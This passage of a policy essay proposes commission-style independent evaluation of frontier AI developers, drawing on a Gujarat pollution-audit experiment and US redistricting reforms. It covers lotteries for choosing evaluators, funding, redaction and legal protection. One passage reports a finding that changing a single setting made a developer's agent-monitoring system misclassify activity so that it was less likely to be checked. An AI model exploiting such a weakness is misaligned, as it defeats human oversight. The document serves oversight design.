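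Brundage and colleagues propose a similar oversight board for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. California's new law takes a step in this direction by having a state agency approve independent verification organizations (IVOs). Gujarat's old system is a warning. Its auditors also needed approval and could lose their licences, but the regulator rarely checked their reports closely. An oversight board that closely inspected AI evaluators' work could do better.

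### Which lessons carry over

The Gujarat experiment supports preventing the interested party from choosing or paying the judge, as Michigan did with its lottery and guaranteed budget. It also supports letting outsiders repeat the work, since repeat checks exposed false pollution readings much as simulated maps can expose a gerrymander. The factories' response, like Ohio's experience with rejected maps, suggests that an honest verdict changes little unless the interested party expects consequences.

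The evidence gives less support to reformers' efforts to find commissioners without conflicts of interest. In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, so rules about who hires an AI evaluator may matter more than rules about the evaluator's background. The researchers didn't test partisan balance, public meetings, lawsuits or cooling-off periods.

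The Gujarat experiment also cannot show which part of the new system worked. The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks together because the sample was too small to test them separately. Michigan's reform has the same problem, but it is much clearer in Gujarat that the package as a whole caused the improvement, because the researchers chose at random which factories received it.

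Two comparisons, neither randomised, give some hints about the effects of the new system's separate parts. Auditors under the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began in the second year. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old system where someone had recently checked their work.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform they tested depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with repeat checks. Without those checks, auditors could take higher pay and still invent readings. So the experiment doesn't support copying only one part, such as paying AI evaluators from a shared fund while developers still choose them.

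Copying the whole package would also be difficult. Two teams measuring the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar numbers. Some AI tests are like this, such as counting how many set hacking tasks a model completes. Others need judgement, like METR's highly uncertain estimate of Anthropic's research speed, and two honest teams could easily disagree. Paying evaluators to match each other's judgements might teach them to agree without making them more accurate.

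Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to evaluate them. Each evaluator would also need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, but that would also give the two sides more time to become friends.

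## What would a commission-style separation look like for frontier AI?

Under a commission-style system, frontier developers would still build their models but would no longer control who evaluates them, who pays the evaluators or what the evaluators may publish. Kalkar and colleagues have worked out much of such a system, although many of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. Redistricting commissions help with open questions, such as who should run the system and what should happen when a developer won't cooperate.

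Brundage and colleagues instead want private auditors to check developers' safety claims, with a non-profit board to audit the auditors. Charnock and colleagues want developers to host evaluators permanently. The table compares all three proposals, and its last column adds ideas drawn from the commissions.

| Question | Kalkar and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Ideas from the commissions |
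|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | An independent administrator | Left open, but standard contracts should discourage shopping for a lenient auditor | The developer and the evaluator agree | A lottery among qualified evaluators |
| Who pays? | Developers, through a compulsory fund | No model recommended yet | Left open, but evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer | A minimum budget fixed by law |
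| What if the developer refuses access? | Binding arbitration, then a finding of "insufficient evidence" | The auditor draws a negative conclusion | The developer must give a reason, and serious concerns go to its board | An automatic hold on the release |
| What keeps the system in place? | Legislation | Government purchasing rules, insurance and possibly legislation | An agreement with the developer | Fixed terms for the people in charge, and removal only on stated grounds |

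### Choosing the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which the designation body would approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), but a separately governed administrator would assign an IVO to each evaluation. Neither developers nor IVOs would help run the administrator.

The designation body would approve each IVO for particular kinds of work, so one qualified to evaluate AI tutors couldn't automatically assess a model's hacking skills. It would leave model evaluations to the IVOs but recheck some of their work, including evaluations picked at random and those that drew credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated faults would stop getting assignments.

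The designation body could be an existing organisation, inside or outside government. ABET, a non-profit, accredits engineering degrees in the United States. In Dubai's international financial centre, the data protection commissioner uses existing powers to accredit the bodies that certify AI systems, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Dubai's approach is unusual, since 90 of the 136 provisions in that study relied on self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party.

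Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, IVOs would bid for work by submitting evaluation plans. A committee would check their expertise, staffing and security before comparing prices. The developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

A committee with this much discretion could have favourites, or developers could lobby it. An alternative, borrowed from the commissions, is a lottery among all the IVOs that meet the standard. But a lottery gives an excellent evaluator no better chance than a barely adequate one. The administrator could correct for this by giving more tickets to IVOs whose past work had held up well, much as Michigan weights its draw of commissioners.

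### How a lottery changes the odds

As a made-up example, suppose the designation body has approved 12 evaluators, and three are lenient enough to pass a dangerous model that the other nine would fail.

| How the evaluator is chosen | Calculation | Chance of a lenient result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks | – | 100% |
| Lottery among all 12 | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| The developer strikes two strict evaluators before the lottery | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
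| A public panel then also strikes two lenient ones | 1 ÷ 8 | 12.5% |
| Lottery for two evaluators from all 12, and both are lenient | (3 ÷ 12) × (2 ÷ 11) | 4.5% |

The developer gains little from its strikes because it can't name the replacement. The public panel gains more from the same number of strikes because there are fewer lenient evaluators to remove, but only if it knows who they are. If it struck two names at random, the chance of selecting a lenient evaluator would stay at 30%.

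A developer would probably know more about the evaluators than the panel, because it would have watched several of them work. Unless the panel can see the designation body's reviews of each IVO, it would be safer to allow only objections for a stated reason, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, than to allow free strikes.

Drawing two evaluators works even if nobody knows who is lenient, but the two would disagree about a dangerous model 41% of the time. If the administrator then drew a third evaluator and followed the majority, the model would pass 12.7% of the time, about as often as after both rounds of strikes. Using more evaluators would mean more work for a small profession.

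### Who would run the system?

Whoever controls the designation body can influence every later step. Brundage and colleagues want their oversight board to have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government could capture the board. Kalkar and colleagues want members of the committee that assigns evaluators to serve fixed terms and stand aside when they have a conflict of interest. Developers and IVOs could give the committee technical advice but not vote on assignments.

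Colorado's rules for its redistricting commissions suggest a way to balance the remaining interests. Imagine a designation body with nine members:

- three from organisations that buy or insure AI systems
- three from groups that represent people whom AI could harm
- three with ties to neither, such as retired judges or safety engineers from other industries.

Approving an evaluator would take six votes, including at least one from an unaffiliated member. Neither the buyers and insurers nor the public-interest groups could block a decision alone, since the other six members could outvote them. The two groups also couldn't approve an evaluator together without an unaffiliated member's support, which matters because businesses that use AI may also prefer quick, cheap approvals.

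Developers would have no vote on this body, because even rivals may all want lenient evaluations. They could still comment on proposed rules and challenge decisions.

The three unaffiliated members would be the most tempting targets for capture. A panel of auditors could screen applicants and fill these seats by lot, as California does for part of its commission. The law could also limit removal to serious misconduct or neglect and let a court review it, the protection that saved the job of Arizona's commission chair in 2011. Without such limits, governments could use the power to remove board members, which Brundage and colleagues would give them, to punish unwelcome decisions.

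### Who may not evaluate a developer?

The clearest conflict of interest is owning shares in the company. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds its shares directly, or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues apply the ban only to the lead auditor and ask other team members to disclose their holdings, because many experts own shares in frontier developers. The stricter rule is safer, but it could exclude people whose skills are hard to replace.

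Neither rule clearly covers shares in a rival. An evaluator who owned shares in one developer could profit from a harsh report on another. A rule for frontier AI should therefore cover shares in every frontier developer, or at least require evaluators to disclose them.

Recent employees pose a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. For AI, a ban of one or two years on moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction, might be workable.

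Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, including help fixing the problems they find. An evaluator that sold such services would have a reason to look for problems it could fix, and to overlook some in the hope of a larger contract.

Financial dependence is harder to avoid. Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An evaluator that worked equally for six frontier developers and nobody else would get almost 17% of its income from each. A shared fund would largely remove this problem because the fund, not the developers, would pay the evaluator.

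Evaluators have started to write their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, covers several parts of the relationship with a developer:

- Payment must not depend on the results.
- Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
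- Evaluators must be free to choose their methods.
- Reports should identify the evaluator and describe the scope of the work, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

AEF-1 could help readers spot a weak evaluation, but disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and a developer can meet the standard while choosing its own evaluator. Outsiders may also struggle to check compliance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects, had to judge their independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret. A public standard contract would help outsiders check.

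### Paying for it

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes companies pay into a common fund in advance. Fees would depend on how much work an evaluation required. A public body would approve the fund's budget, and independent accountants would check its books every year. The money would go into five accounts:

1. Evaluations and continued monitoring.
2. A reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto this work.
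3. Grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators.
4. Reports to the public on patterns across evaluations.
5. Administration, security and appeals.

IVOs would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since paying them by the fault could encourage them to exaggerate. The United States has a partial model in drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency makes the decision.

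A voluntary fund would be easier to start. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those working with each company.

If six companies paid that much every year, they would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest about $400 million a year in their evaluation partnership. A voluntary fund could therefore have less money than one developer's chosen evaluator. It could also lose contributors when its findings became inconvenient.

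Meta offers a precedent for voluntary funding. It set up a trust, initially with $130 million over six years, to pay for an outside board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company to add more.

Even with compulsory fees, whoever approves the budget could cut it to weaken the evaluators. Michigan protects its redistricting commission with a guaranteed minimum budget. An AI law could likewise set a minimum budget based on the number of models that need evaluation.

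Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model because there is little evidence about the alternatives. One option they find promising is for insurers to pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, so they may have little interest in the worst dangers.

### What the public would see

Under Kalkar and colleagues' system, the developer and the designation body would get the full report. Regulators and courts would also get it if they needed to act. The public would get a short, standardized statement of what the IVO evaluated, the overall result and its limitations.

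A short statement protects secrets, but it gives outsiders little to check. Michigan's redistricting commission must publish enough data for others to reproduce its work. The detailed quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend come closer to that standard. Evaluators would keep editorial control of the reports, and developers would have a limited time to redact only sensitive information.

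Deciding what counts as sensitive is difficult. Dario Amodei's list of grounds for redaction includes commercially sensitive information, which could cover almost any useful evidence about how a company develops AI. So setting the grounds in advance wouldn't be enough. Someone who has read the full report should also decide whether each redaction fits them.

Brundage and colleagues would send redaction disputes to an arbitrator or a standards body. The arbitrator could also ask whether a less revealing sentence would serve the same purpose. Many of the redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic might have survived this test, but readers would have known that an outsider had judged them necessary. The arbitrator would have to work quickly to avoid what happened in Michigan, where the state supreme court released the redistricting commission's legal memos when there was little time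 left to use them.

Colorado requires people paid to lobby its redistricting commissions to report the payments within 72 hours. An AI law could apply the same rule to anyone a developer pays to lobby the designation body or the administrator. Washington's commissioners approved maps before anyone had finished drawing them. To avoid a similar problem, an evaluator's verdict shouldn't count until the evaluator has written down the reasons.

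### Lawsuits against evaluators and their overseers

An evaluator that publishes a damaging finding risks a lawsuit from a much richer company. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid the riskiest models for this reason. They recommend a safe harbour, which would legally protect evaluators who act in good faith, follow agreed testing rules and handle sensitive information responsibly. It would also bar developers from punishing them by suspending their accounts.

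Charnock and colleagues would put similar protection in the contract between the developer and the evaluator, which wouldn't require a new law. But a contract normally binds only those who sign it, so it wouldn't stop the developer's customers or investors from suing.

Protection can also go too far. The Great American AI Act would shield even careless evaluators. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. Their conditional protection is better because an evaluator would lose it by ignoring accepted practice.

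The designation body should be open to lawsuits too. This idea comes mainly from the commissions, where courts corrected unlawful maps and stopped politicians from removing a commissioner. A court could review whether the body had followed its own rules, dealt with conflicts of interest and given reasons for its decisions, without having to decide whether a model was safe.

Developers and rejected evaluators would have an obvious reason to sue, but members of the public might struggle to show that a lenient approval had harmed them, especially if the feared disaster hadn't happened. The law could have a public advocate bring such cases, so that courts would hear complaints about leniency as well as strictness. Judges would also need the power to order a new evaluation by someone else. Without it, they could end up like Ohio's court, which kept rejecting maps but couldn't replace them.

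### When access or agreement breaks down

Kalkar and colleagues describe what should happen if a developer objects to a request for information:

1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan explaining what it wants to find out and what evidence it needs.
2. The designation body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. The developer can object but must propose an alternative.
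4. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

If important evidence is still missing, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which stops a developer from passing by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do.

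Neither response has much effect if the developer can release the model anyway. The developer might prefer an "insufficient evidence" finding to a clear report of a serious fault, just as New York's legislature could prefer a failed commission to a neutral map. A stronger fallback would automatically hold the release until the evidence arrived.

The three proposals don't give evaluators this power. Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO's findings to serve as evidence for regulators and courts, which would decide how to respond. An automatic hold could preserve that division if the law imposed it when a developer refused access, regardless of the IVO's view of the model.

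A hold would also give evaluators leverage, and some might ask for far more than they needed or take too long, so they would need a deadline too. If an evaluator missed it through its own fault, the administrator could draw a replacement by lot, and a regulator could decide whether to allow the release in the meantime.

A hold works less well for a model that the developer already uses internally. If the company's board ignored an evaluator's concerns, a regulator might have to restrict the model's internal use, which would be harder to monitor than a public release.

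When a developer disputes a finding itself, Kalkar and colleagues would have the administrator appoint one or more other IVOs to review it. The money would come from the reserve account, and nobody from the original evaluation would take part in the review. Any remaining disagreement would stay on the record. This is better than forcing a single answer, because honest experts can disagree about evidence as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed.

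### Making the system last

The voluntary version could start almost immediately. Charnock and colleagues urge developers to host evaluators now, under agreements that settle access, publication and legal protection in advance. But a developer can decline to renew its agreement, and companies that never sign avoid the cost and embarrassment of being examined. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could make even well-intentioned companies less willing to take part.

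Legislation would bind the reluctant companies too. Brundage and colleagues see government purchasing as a step towards legislation, because agencies could refuse to buy models that hadn't passed an audit. That would give the government no leverage over developers that don't sell to it. A federal law covering every large developer would be the closest equivalent to a national ban on gerrymandering. No company would fall behind its US rivals by complying, though foreign competitors might still escape the law.

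State law could be a useful way to test this separation. California's SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. However, Congress could override state laws, and a later legislature could repeal them, as Utah's did with the redistricting reform its voters had passed.

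The law should set the rules that protect independence, such as who assigns evaluators and who can remove members of the designation body. It should leave the tests to a standards body, because a test written into law could be obsolete within months. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish lasting goals from changing practices.

### Could evaluators still work inside the company?

Embedded access and independent assignment solve different problems. Charnock and colleagues show why access matters. In a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify an AI agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be checked. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the finished model would probably have missed it.

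The administrator could therefore assign an embedded team for a fixed term of perhaps two years. The team would have time to learn the company's systems, and neither side could extend the arrangement. A second evaluator, based elsewhere, could repeat some of the work without warning, in case friendships make the embedded team less critical. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotation and outside review, but they leave the basic agreement to the developer and the evaluator.

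### Are there enough experts?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

A rough calculation suggests that a modest system is still possible. METR's autumn team at Anthropic had 2.5 full-time people, so teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would need 15. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover at least three areas: monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. If each area needed a team the size of METR's, the total would be 45 people, or 90 if a second evaluator also covered everything.

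The shortage of evaluators is worse within each speciality. If only three organisations could assess biological risks and one was lenient, a lottery would pick it a third of the time. A developer allowed to strike two names could remove both strict evaluators and guarantee itself the lenient one. Developers should therefore not be allowed strikes until the pool is much larger, and in some fields a committee may have to assign evaluators until there are enough for a lottery.

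Several measures could enlarge the pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would let organisations form teams and would give grants to new ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills but don't work for a developer. Until these measures take effect, requiring too many companies to be evaluated would encourage rushed work.

### Would it leak secrets or slow developers down?

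Developers may object that a lottery forces them to share secrets with people they didn't choose, some of whom will later evaluate a rival. Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could similarly object to an evaluator on documented security grounds, and an arbitrator would decide whether the concern was genuine.

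Charnock and colleagues suggest other precautions that are routine in banking and nuclear inspection, such as company-owned devices, limits on taking notes away and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, evaluated a Google DeepMind model. Google's researchers wrote that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Similar tools that protect both sides have so far worked mainly on small models.

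Delay is a more serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, so a new round of bidding and arbitration for each model could delay every release. Assigning evaluators for a fixed term would avoid most of this delay, because they would already have access when a new model was ready. Charnock and colleagues add that some tests can run during training. Arbitration would still take time, but the developer could avoid much of it by agreeing to reasonable requests early.

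Evaluation may also prevent delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Evaluators might not have prevented it, but the cost of evaluation should be compared with the cost of such incidents.

### Would the evaluators all think alike?

A lottery can't help if every evaluator has the same blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that close ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture". They worry that current laws focus on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms, such as a faulty system that screens job applicants. Someone else might worry that evaluators exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe. Both complaints are about what evaluators choose to look for, which rules about shares and consulting contracts don't address.

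Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have lawmakers decide which risks need independent evaluation. The mixed board could also help by approving evaluators with different backgrounds. Evaluators could also be given cases with known faults, mixed in with their ordinary work so that they don't know which are tests. If several missed the same kind of fault, the designation body would have evidence of a shared blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are much harder to detect than financial ones and need more research.

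### Would it waste what developers know?

A developer's staff know their model better than any outside assessor does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, presents outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own testing, for use "where appropriate". That lets developers direct outsiders to the questions they consider useful.

A commission-style system would still rely on developers for information. Their staff could explain how the systems work, point out weaknesses and correct factual errors in a draft report. Developers could also publish their objections alongside the findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar rights of reply, provided developers can't use them to pressure the auditor.

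The evaluator would decide which questions to ask and when the answers were good enough. A developer that explains its own system can still influence what the evaluator notices, as Michigan's consultants did with the state's redistricting commissioners. Evaluators could reduce that influence by choosing which staff to interview and checking their answers against the developer's internal records.
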